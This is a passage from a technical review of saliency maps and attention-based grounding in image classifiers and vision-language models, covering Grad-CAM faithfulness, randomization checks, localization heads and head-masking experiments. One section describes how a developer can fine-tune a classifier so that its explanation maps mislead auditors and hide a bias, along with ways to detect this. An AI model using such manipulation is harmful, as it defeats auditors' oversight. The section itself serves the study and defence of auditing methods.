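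This gap between what the map highlights and what the model used also exists in ordinary networks. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note that the last feature maps typically have 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image. With a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels in the enlarged map, but in a deep network the cell's value can depend on most of the image. If a classifier recognizes a train by its rails, the evidence may reach the score through cells over the locomotive, which would make the map brightest there.

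Plain CAM has the same weakness, even though its values add up to the score. In a related point about comparing methods, Rao and colleagues note that Grad-CAM at the last layer has a much easier task than a method that traces the score back to the pixels, because Grad-CAM explains only the classification head and treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing.

### Randomization checks

A map that depends on the network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a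 network trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to the pixels, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failed methods barely changed as Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the network's weights. They compare these two methods to edge detectors, which also trace the outlines of objects convincingly but don't use a trained model.

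Failing this check is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favor. In the two-cell example, replacing the trained weights (1, 0) with random weights (0.2, −0.8) makes the average gradient −0.3, so after clipping the Grad-CAM map changes from (2, 2) to (0, 0). Grad-CAM passes because its map changed, even though the original map marked a cell that the network ignored. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, which is far less than an auditor needs to know.

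Whether a method passes the weight test also depends on how researchers measure change in the maps and on the task. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. By one of them, structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

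Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule out methods. Later work still mentions their result when introducing Grad-CAM, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that pathologists using Grad-CAM report which layer they chose, run randomization checks, test whether removing or adding the highlighted pixels changes the model's confidence, and compare the map with expert annotations. Of these, only the pixel tests directly address whether the model used the highlighted region, since agreement with experts measures the map's plausibility.

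### Fine-tuning a model to produce misleading maps

The errors described so far are all unintentional, but Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that a developer can also cause them on purpose. They fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) to produce misleading maps while keeping their accuracy. The maps were misleading for images in general, including validation images not used in fine-tuning.

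The researchers tried three kinds of uninformative map on 10,000 validation images and counted successes using thresholds they had chosen. Grad-CAM maps that marked the image's border succeeded on 82% to 97% of images, depending on the classifier. The success rate was 96% to nearly 100% for maps that left out the areas originally marked most strongly, and 67% to 81% for maps whose centre had moved from its original position. Accuracy on the most likely label fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points, which an auditor without the original model would be unlikely to notice.

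A more ambitious version tried to swap the maps for two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" would mark a fire engine and the map for "fire engine" would mark an elephant. This worked less reliably, succeeding for 76% of elephant maps and 88% of fire engine maps on ResNet50, 1% and 70% on VGG19, and 4% and 0% on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested on DenseNet121 whether fine-tuning had changed what the classifier used, in which case the new maps could be accurate. They disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by each map. When they followed the original model's map, the scores of the original and manipulated models fell almost identically. When they followed the manipulated model's map, the scores fell less than when they chose pixels at random. The manipulated model therefore still seemed to rely on much the same regions as before, although its map highlighted others.

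Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator who receives only the manipulated model could not detect a bias hidden in this way. Their own pixel test may partly solve this problem, because an auditor can run it with only the submitted model and its map. A map that does worse than random pixels is a clear warning, but a subtler manipulation might keep enough of the important pixels in the map to pass.

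Comparing Grad-CAM maps with those from another method could also help. One such method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. When the researchers manipulated a model's Grad-CAM maps, its LRP maps met their criterion for misleading on at most 31% of images in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and map type. The protection is limited, since manipulating the LRP maps altered Grad-CAM maps more often than the reverse.

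HiResCAM would probably not have prevented the deception. ResNet50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so all three methods give the same map at its last convolutional layer, and the border maps succeeded most often on this classifier. A map can add up to the score and still mislead if evidence from the centre of the image reaches the score through cells at the edge. Training widened this existing gap between a cell's position and the location of its evidence.

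### What the alternatives cost

HiResCAM removes the averaging error with little extra computation, since it uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM. Its main drawbacks are rougher maps and slightly lower localization scores, which matter little to an auditor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as restoring faithfulness while losing some smoothness, though the proof behind that claim covers only the restricted architecture.

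LayerCAM also works cell by cell, but it discards negative gradients before adding up the feature maps, as the formulas in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) show. Suppose one cell has the value 4 in each of two feature maps, and the gradients are 1 and −1. HiResCAM gives the cell 0 because the two contributions cancel, while LayerCAM drops the negative one and gives it 4. LayerCAM avoids marking cells that the later layers don't use at all, but it can mark cells with no net effect on the score.

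Neither method closes the gap between cells and pixels. One remedy is to take the map from an earlier layer, where cells are smaller and draw on less of the image. But HiResCAM's proof doesn't apply there, and Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localized poorly everywhere except near the final layer. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies an early layer's map by the maps of all the selected deeper layers. This removes much of the noise and keeps the finer detail, but the product omits any evidence that one of the maps missed, and it no longer divides the score among locations.

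Other methods trace the score back to the input pixels. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one. Its raw maps are very noisy, but Rao and colleagues found that blurring them helped. On VGG19, with a blur window of 257 pixels on images 448 pixels wide, the blurred maps outperformed last-layer Grad-CAM at picking out the right photograph in a grid. These maps explain the whole network, but such a wide blur loses much of the pixel-level detail.

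Some methods are also harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over many noisy copies of an image. In a test by Heo and colleagues, manipulating VGG19 until its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong lowered its top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the top five predictions) by about 10 percentage points. An auditor would be much more likely to notice a loss of that size.

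### Benchmarks with known evidence

The blocked strip and the rebuilt grid show for certain what could not have affected the output. They are less useful for checking whether a map marks everything that did. Other benchmarks try to check this by controlling which parts of an image carry information about the label.

Domeniconi and colleagues placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape had the same mix of backgrounds, so their classifiers could not have reached their accuracy of about 99% from the background. The researchers treated the whole shape as the correct map. This is reasonable but not certain, since a classifier might recognize a triangle from one corner, and a map that marked only that corner would score lower even though it was accurate.

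The benchmark was used mainly to test the scores that people rely on when no correct map is available. The widely used Average Drop, which hides everything outside the highlighted area and measures the fall in the model's confidence, agreed least with the known evidence. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect Average Drop because it hides nothing. A map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real methods. The ROAD score, which compares the effects of removing the most and least important pixels, correctly rated such maps as poor. A good result on a deletion test is therefore weak evidence unless the test also rejects uninformative maps.

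*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a smaller test in which a classifier learned to rely on a marker in a 5 × 5 pixel corner of the image. Grad-CAM's peak fell in that corner in all of the images with the marker and in 92% of those without it. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because the map reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. That interpretation is right if the classifier treats an empty corner as evidence for another label. Otherwise, the map marks a place that did not affect the answer. Adding the marker to the clean images would show whether the classifier responds to that corner, which the map alone cannot establish.

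Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses XAI-TRIS, a set of small images that each contain a simple block shape in noise. In one version, smoothing makes the noise around the shape resemble the noise on top of it. A model can use the surrounding pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it, although those pixels alone carry no information about the label. The benchmark counts highlighting these pixels as a false positive, but if a model does use them this way, the highlighting is faithful because the model's output depends on them.

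An auditor who sees such a mark may wrongly conclude that the model used a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods alone cannot distinguish a model that cancels out a distracting feature from one that relies on it as a cue. The study found that five such methods highlighted a watermark whether, in training, it had predicted the label, been unrelated to the label or never appeared.

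Results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that the rankings changed with the architecture. CAM-based methods scored highest for falling inside bounding boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers, but a stricter comparison with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this success came from the bounding-box test being too easy. On transformers whose attention spans the whole image, the CAM-based maps were also less stable when the input changed slightly. Because attention mixes information across patches, a cell's position in these models is an even weaker guide to where its evidence came from.

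## Grounding that emerges in vision-language models without location labels

Class activation maps are a by-product of training on labels, and VLMs, which learn to produce text about images, have a similar by-product. When a VLM writes "cat", part of its attention tends to fall on the patches that show the cat, although the training objective never scored where it fell. Researchers call this emergent grounding.

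The claim that grounding emerges without location labels can mean either that nobody trained the model's attention to find objects or that the model never saw any location data. Most of the evidence from full-size models supports only the first meaning.

### What location data the models had seen

Many of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its developers fine-tuned it on about 665,000 examples. According to *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), these include visual grounding data from RefCOCO, which matches short phrases to the objects they describe, and Visual Genome, which matches descriptions to image regions. LLaVA-1.5 therefore learned about locations through text, but its attention was never compared with a box or mask during training.

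Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, describe LLaVA-1.5 as a model without grounding supervision, but their appendix lists Visual Genome among its training data. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, concede in an appendix that training on box coordinates may explain why the LLaVA models can localize. Some newer models are deliberately trained on such data. For example, the 22 million instruction examples used to train *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) include a category for grounding and counting.

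### Attend-and-segment

Cao and colleagues turn attention into object outlines with a method they call attend-and-segment:

1. The model describes the image. As it produces each token, the researchers record the attention weights on the visual tokens from every head in every layer.
2. They average the weights over all heads and layers, which leaves one map per output token.
3. They subtract the average of these maps over the whole description.
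4. For each noun phrase, they average the maps for its main noun, enlarge the result to the size of the image and find the highest point.
5. They give this point to SAM, the general-purpose segmentation model, which outlines the object there.

If Aᵢ is the averaged map for token *i* and the description has *r* tokens, the subtraction is

Aᵢ − (1/r) Σⱼ Aⱼ

This step matters because some background patches attract attention whatever word the model is generating. Suppose an image has four patches, with a cat in the second and a dog in the fourth. The map for "cat" is (0.30, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02) and the map for "dog" is (0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.10), so both peak on the background in the first patch. Their average is (0.30, 0.06, 0.02, 0.06). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.04, 0, −0.04) for "cat" and (0, −0.04, 0, 0.04) for "dog", and each map now peaks on the correct animal.

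The subtraction can also delete real evidence. If the model used a cue in the first patch for both words, the subtraction would remove that cue too. For example, if a model relied on the rails for every object it named in a railway scene, its maps could omit the rails.

Cao and colleagues tested the points separately from SAM's outlines, using everyday scenes from COCO. For LLaVA-1.5, 34.0% of the points fell on an object of the right category, compared with 10.5% for random points. Attention therefore carries information about location, but its highest point still missed about two thirds of the time.

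They also used a benchmark in which a model describes an image and supplies a mask for each phrase. Its main score, mask recall, depends on how well both the masks and the phrases match the annotations. METEOR measures how closely the description matches one written by a person. DiffLMM is a version of LLaVA-1.5 that Cao and colleagues built by adding features from an image generator to its vision encoder.

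| Model | Fine-tuned for grounding | Mask recall | Mask IoU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | Yes | 29.0 | 56.8 | 15.8 |
| LISA | Yes | 35.5 | 61.7 | 12.9 |
| GLaMM | Yes | 40.8 | 65.6 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with attend-and-segment | No | 42.7 | 59.3 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with attend-and-segment | No | 44.2 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| DiffLMM with attend-and-segment | No | 44.2 | 62.1 | 18.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 beat GLaMM on recall even though its masks were less accurate, probably in part because its descriptions were better. Better descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-NeXT also beat GLaMM, with equally accurate masks and a slightly lower METEOR score. The paper's later version, *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, raises the recall figures to 43.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 46.4 for DiffLMM. It also softens the main claim, concluding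 that models learn grounding implicitly "to some extent".

Much of the masks' quality comes from SAM. On the validation images, DiffLMM's recall was 46.6 when SAM received only the highest point of the attention map and 36.5 when it received the whole map. Cao and colleagues explain that attention tends to concentrate on a few key points of an object. The VLM therefore supplies a location and SAM supplies the shape, so a neat outline around a train doesn't mean that the VLM attended to the whole train.

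### Localization heads

Kang and colleagues found that a few individual attention heads, which they call localization heads, consistently marked the object that a phrase described, while averaging attention over all heads gave a sparse, noisy map. To find these heads, they give the model an image and a phrase, then make two measurements of each head's attention from the last token of the phrase, which can draw on all the earlier words.

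The attention sum is the total weight that a head gives to visual tokens. Most heads give these tokens little weight. Kang and colleagues sort the heads by their average attention sum and set the cutoff where the curve of sorted values bends most sharply, which is 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Spatial entropy measures how scattered the attention is. The researchers mark every patch whose weight is above the image's average and group the marked patches that touch. If pₙ is the share of marked patches in group *n*, the entropy is

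H = −Σₙ pₙ log pₙ

A single group gives zero. Two groups of six and two patches have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.56 with natural logarithms.

For each of 1,000 image and phrase pairs from RefCOCO's training set, Kang and colleagues list the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that pass the cutoff. They keep the three heads that appear on these lists most often. This selection uses no boxes or masks. To locate a new phrase, they smooth and add the three heads' maps, mark the patches above the average, and draw a box around the largest marked area.

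The next table gives the percentage of phrases whose box reached an IoU of at least 0.5 on the validation images. RefCOCOg is a related dataset with longer phrases.

| Model | Source of the box | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | Earlier method without grounding training | 65.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | Three heads | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Three heads | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Three heads | 87.2 | 84.3 |
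| Shikra-7B | Fine-tuned to write boxes | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Ferret-13B | Fine-tuned to write boxes | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | Fine-tuned to write boxes | 92.8 | 89.8 |

The heads of LLaVA-1.5 nearly match Shikra and Ferret, but its training data included RefCOCO too. The older LLaVA-7B predates that training mixture and still reached 80.3%, so RefCOCO training does not seem to be necessary. The two LLaVA versions differ in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much RefCOCO helped.

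Kang and colleagues also compared the heads with the boxes the models wrote as text. On RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote an accurate box for only 2.9% of the phrases, while its three heads located 82.3%. The 2.9% is oddly low for a model whose training included box data, and the way the researchers asked for the boxes may partly explain it. Still, the heads clearly carried location information that the model's text did not.

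Across ten models, the average segmentation score on RefCOCO rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image worked worse than using a fixed set. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, it lowered the share of accurate boxes from 87.2% to 67.4%. On any one image, a head can attend to a compact area that has nothing to do with the phrase.

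Kang and colleagues argue that selecting heads by how often they qualify solves this problem, but in principle it might not. A head that put most of its attention on the same corner patch in every image would have a high attention sum and zero entropy each time, so it would rank near the top. However, in every model the researchers tested, the heads they selected most often also tended to overlap best with human-drawn masks of the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7. An auditor who applied the method to a new model would need to repeat that check, which requires some location labels.

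The success of single heads is compatible with a result from Cao and colleagues, who found that single heads did far worse than the average over all heads. In DiffLMM, single heads had a mean recall of 18.4, compared with 46.6 for the average over all heads. But Cao and colleagues tried only 16 evenly spaced heads out of roughly a thousand. They also removed the shared background pattern from their average, while Kang and colleagues evaluated the raw average.

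The main limitation for an audit is that RefCOCO supplies the phrase. If the phrase is "the train on the left" and the heads mark that train, the model can evidently connect the words to the right place. This doesn't show that it would use the train rather than the rails to decide what kind of vehicle is in the picture. Researchers have to disable or redirect these heads to find out whether an answer depends on them.

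### The best map may belong to another word

Attend-and-segment uses the attention map at the noun that names the object, but Siam (2025), in *PixFoundation*, found that the best map often occurs at a different phrase. Siam used 300 images with hand-drawn outlines of small or easily overlooked things, such as a butterfly's feet. Siam asked models to identify each thing, then checked the attention map for every noun phrase in the response.

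The best masks often came from words for colour, position and parts of objects. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to identify the flame of a match, the best mask came from "the top", in a sentence about where the flame was. For the minute hand of a clock it came from "the 12 o'clock position", and for a dog's face from "a black and white dog". The best masks also tended to come late in the response, most often in the last 40% of the text for the LLaVA models and the last 60% for Cambrian-1.

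LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average IoU of 11.2% with attend-and-segment, which used the phrase closest in meaning to the object's name. Siam then tried every noun phrase, took three candidate masks from SAM for each, and used the true outline to choose the best mask. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average to 38.0% and Cambrian-1's from 15.1% to 56.1%. GLaMM, which was trained on masks, averaged 47.4%.

These figures are too favourable because Siam used the true outline to choose the best mask. When Siam replaced LLaVA's attention peaks with the same number of random points and again kept the best mask, the average IoU was 26.4%. More than half of the improvement from 11.2% to 38.0% could therefore come from many attempts. Some of the wins for colour and position words are probably luck for the same reason. When GPT-4o chose the mask without seeing the true outline, the average IoU was 25.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B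 and 30.3% for Cambrian-1.

Auditors who read attention only at the object's name may miss a location that the model found correctly. If they instead search the maps for every word, they will often find a convincing one, but they will have chosen it because it looks plausible.

### How words become linked to scenes during training

The cleanest evidence that grounding can emerge without location labels comes from small models. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from random weights, so they knew exactly what data the models had been trained on. They first used transcripts of speech to and by children, which include written notes about the scene. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn from the transcripts that "book" in the notes and "book"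 in speech go together.

The models learned only to predict the next token. To test them, Wu and colleagues compared how well they predicted a spoken word when the notes mentioned the same object and when the notes mentioned a different one. They call the difference the grounding information gain:

G = log [P(word | matching scene) / P(word | different scene)]

For example, if a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a book and 0.05 after a scene with a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns, using ten sentence templates per noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

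In transformers, the gain grew throughout training. Early on, it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared close together in the training text. That relationship weakened while the gain kept rising, so co-occurrence can't fully explain the gain. Mamba-2, a different architecture, showed the same pattern. LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, learned the co-occurrences but gained little from a matching scene.

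Wu and colleagues then traced the link to two kinds of attention head, using a measure that multiplies each attention weight by its effect on the prediction error. This partly addresses the problem that a large raw attention weight can contribute very little. Gather heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4 of a 12-layer transformer, collect context into the scene token. Aggregate heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, carry information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. In one example, a child in the notes is painting a picture of a horse, and the speech begins "my favorite animal is the". A single head in layer 7 uses the scene's "horse" to make the spoken "horse" more likely.

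The researchers found an average of 0.07 aggregate heads per test after 500 training steps, 2.3 after 5,000 and 6.7 after 20,000. Disabling the aggregate heads made the right word harder to predict, but disabling the gather heads did not.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and dialogues about them. They replaced the written notes with image patches from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which had been trained only on images. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object. Matching images again made the right word easier to predict, though by less than matching notes had. After 20,000 training steps, an average of 10.7 heads drew at least 90% of their measured influence from patches inside the object's box. After 100,000 steps, the average was 13.9. The researchers used the boxes only to find these heads, not to train the model.

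This shows that next-word prediction can create heads that draw on the right part of an image, but not how much of LLaVA-1.5's grounding ability arose this way. Wu and colleagues found many heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they leave systematic detection and testing at that scale as an open problem. LLaVA's vision encoder had already learned from text, and its visual tokens may hold information about distant parts of the image.

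### Attention sinks and image borders

The background patches that attend-and-segment has to subtract are attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention because of their internal features, regardless of the text the model is producing. In one of Cao and colleagues' images, a few background patches above a dog's head received more attention than the animals did, and this hardly changed from word to word. Earlier work on vision transformers suggests that networks reuse such uninformative patches for internal computation.

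In *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), Berger, Chechik and Dalal found that attention also favours the edges of the image. They gave four recent VLMs 1,800 image-question pairs and averaged the attention on each patch over all layers, heads and output tokens. Enrichment is a region's share of the attention divided by its share of the patches, so a region with 20% of the patches and 30% of the attention has an enrichment of 1.5. In the table, "border" means the outermost ring of patches and "centre" means all the others. The last row gives the enrichment of boxes that people drew around the areas needed to answer each question.

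| | Border | Centre | Most enriched patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | Top left corner, 6.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | Bottom left corner, 2.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | Top right corner, 7.79 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | Top right corner, 3.86 |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | Away from the border, 1.87 |

In all four models, the most enriched patch was in a corner, while the human boxes were mostly away from the border. A raw attention map will therefore often peak at a spot that has little relevance to the question.

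Because these figures average over every head, they don't show whether the best localization heads have the same bias. Carefully chosen heads can still have it. Berger and colleagues chose two heads in Qwen3-VL because the model answered more accurately when those heads attended to the objects it mentioned. These heads had strong sinks in the corners before the researchers trained the model to attend to those objects.

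Attention that doesn't match the human boxes can still be faithful, because the model may be using a corner token that holds information about an object in the middle of the image.

### Object information outside the object

*Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for claims about visual representations, tests how far this spreading goes in six vision encoders. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict an object's properties from the encoder's features. Each probe reads the same number of patches in three conditions: patches that cover the object, the same positions in a blank image, and background patches without the object.

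In every encoder, the probes could identify objects and their attributes from background patches as well as object patches. Attention on the background may therefore retrieve information about the object. On natural photographs, the object's own patches still gave better results than the strongest control in five of the six encoders, so position remains a useful clue to what a token contains. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the language model uses it.

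The blank images revealed a different mistake. One probe used features from SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, to predict which cell of a 7 × 7 grid contained the object. It scored 0.991 from the object's patches, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. But a probe that read the same positions in a blank image scored 0.998. The features encode each patch's position, so selecting the patches that cover the object had already given the probe the answer. Without the blank image, a study could easily have concluded that the encoder had located the object.

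An alternative to attention weights is to measure how sensitive the output is to each visual token. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (Gropl, Jung and colleagues) calculates how uncertain a VLM is about its next token and uses gradients to trace that uncertainty back to the visual tokens. It then zooms in on the most relevant regions and repeats the process. It outperformed existing methods on seven benchmarks and four VLM architectures, especially when the answer depended on small details. A token that attracts attention without affecting the model's uncertainty would get a low score, which should help with attention sinks. But the gradients stop at the visual tokens, so a high score still doesn't show which part of the photograph the information came from.

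## Tests of whether models depend on the attention heads that point

Researchers disable attention heads (necessity tests) or redirect them (steering tests) to find out whether a model uses what the heads read from the image. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results depend heavily on how each group chose the heads and what it compared them with.

### Why a model may not use what a head reads

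Each head adds its output to a running total, which later layers may or may not use. Two heads may also supply the same information, in which case disabling just one changes nothing.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, met this problem when they asked VLMs to name the main object in a photograph. They stopped each head of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn from reading the image. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score. They then disabled many heads at once, in many combinations, and fitted a linear model:

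predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕxₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head *h* can read the image and 0 if it can't, so θₕ estimates the head's contribution. Heads that gave the image more attention did not necessarily contribute more. A fairly small set of heads could restore most of the score, but removing it required disabling many more, which suggests that the model can get image information through other heads when some are disabled. The gap between the number of heads needed to restore the score and the number needed to remove it was wider in larger models.

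The heads that attend most strongly to an image may also not be the ones that contribute the most information. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads by how strongly they attended to a target image, and again by how much recoverable information they added to the model's running total. Only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model, were in the top 100 of both rankings.

A head can also matter without changing many answers, so a test that counts only right answers can miss its effect. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026) tested whether LLaVA-1.5-13B could tell which side of a sketch a part of an object was on. Disabling the three heads that most often located such parts barely changed accuracy, which went from 70.1% to 71.3%. But it lowered the model's margin in favour of the right answer from 0.854 to 0.736, while disabling three other heads in the same layers lowered it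 by only 0.010.

### How masking and steering work

Both interventions change the raw scores that determine the attention weights. Write zᵢⱼ for qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, the score between tokens *i* and *j* before the exponential. Masking subtracts a large number β from the score of every image token:

z̃ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − β if *j* is an image token

With β = 10,000, the weights on the image become zero and the head attends only to text. Some researchers instead set the head's whole output to zero, which also removes the information it takes from the text. Kim and colleagues replaced the image information with an average, because the later layers don't normally receive zeros.

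Steering toward a region *r* raises the scores inside it and lowers the scores in the rest of the image:

- z̃ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ + β if *j* is in region *r*
- z̃ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − β if *j* is elsewhere in the image
- z̃ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ if *j* is text

Suppose a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the region, 0.08 to the rest of the image and 0.90 to the text. With β = 3, these weights become about 0.31, 0.003 and 0.69. With β = 10,000, the region gets all the attention. The formula doesn't change the text scores, but the weights must add up to 1, so the text loses its share as the region gains. Strong steering can therefore turn a head that mostly attends to text into one that attends only to the region. If the answer changes, that shows that the model responds to the altered head, but not that it relied on the head before steering.

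Conversely, a model may depend on a set of heads to read the image but have so many other routes that steering those heads does not redirect the answer.

### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that follow whichever part of the image a question is about. They used comic strips with six panels, where the right place to look is unambiguous. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded every head's attention from the last token of the prompt. If A(k, k) is the total attention on panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*, averaged over 500 strips, the gaze score is

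g = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

For example, a head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the first panel scores 0.1, while a head that puts 0.6 on whichever panel the question names scores 0.6. Most of the model's 1,152 heads scored below about 0.05. Gandikota and Bau kept the 100 highest-scoring heads, most of which were in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 36 layers.

They then asked the model about the main event in the whole strip while steering these heads toward one panel, and repeated this for every panel of 500 new strips, for a total of 3,000 trials. Another language model read each answer and picked the panel it best described. It picked the target panel in 83.1% of trials, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This rate was 14.6% when they steered 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, and 0.9% when they steered all 1,152 heads, because the model then produced mostly nonsense. When the researchers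 moved the target every 50 tokens during a longer description, the model kept numbering the panels in order but described whichever panel the heads were attending to.

The effect carried over to photographs. When Gandikota and Bau steered the heads to an object in a COCO image, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads. The effect also appeared in several other models, with peak accuracies of 62.7% to 72.9%, but it was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5-13B (39.0%) and Bunny-3B (8.3%). Gandikota and Bau suggest that steerable heads may form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, but they haven't tested this directly. LLaVA-1.5-13B does have accurate localization heads, so a model can evidently have such heads even when its answers are hard to steer.

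The comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks, because the size of the gap depends on choices that have little to do with the gaze heads. The control scored 14.6% with one way of choosing random heads. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half with the lowest gaze scores, it rose to 38.6%, which is still far below 83.1%. They also counted an answer as a miss if steering left it almost unchanged, so random heads with no effect would score near zero rather than 16.7%.

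### Visual retrieval heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested whether models need the heads that look at the right place. They asked VLMs to write a bounding box for a described object and measured attention from the output tokens, which the model produces while writing the box. A head's score is

s = (1/|Q|) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ

where *t* runs over the set *Q* of output tokens and *j* over the visual tokens inside the correct box. They averaged the score over 200 examples from RefCOCO and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. They then set the output of the top 20 to zero. The table gives the percentage of accurate boxes on RefCOCO for six of the eleven models.

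| Model | All heads working | 20 random heads disabled | 20 visual retrieval heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

Accuracy fell by at least 56 percentage points in all eleven models. Park and colleagues describe drops of up to 80 points, though their own figures show a drop of 85 for InternVL3-8B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling the top five heads lowered accuracy by only 7 points, while disabling the top ten lowered it by 76. This fits the idea that the remaining heads can compensate for disabled ones until too few are left.

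The heads mattered for more than writing boxes, since disabling them lowered accuracy by 9 to 41 points on seven question-answering benchmarks covering colours, counting, spatial relations and diagrams. The models still partly worked with the heads disabled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, wrote boxes in the right format but put them in the wrong place.

These results are strong evidence that the models need these heads, but they don't isolate what the heads read from the image. Setting a head's output to zero also removes what it read from the question, so some of the damage could come from losing information about which object the question described.

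Park and colleagues also found that the choice of tokens affected which heads they selected. In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 51.1% after disabling 20 heads chosen by attention from the prompt, compared with 20.4% after disabling 20 chosen by attention from the output. With 50 heads disabled, the order reversed, with accuracy at 7.2% for the prompt-based selection and 9.3% for the output-based selection.

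### Twelve ways to find heads

The gaze and visual retrieval experiments used different questions, tokens, interventions and controls, so their results can't be compared directly. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, put both methods through the same tests. They varied three choices:

- The question was either ordinal, such as asking what happens in the third panel from the left, or referring, such as "Find the truck."
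- They read attention from the last prompt token, the words of the question or the tokens of the answer.
- The images were strips of comic panels or strips of COCO photographs.

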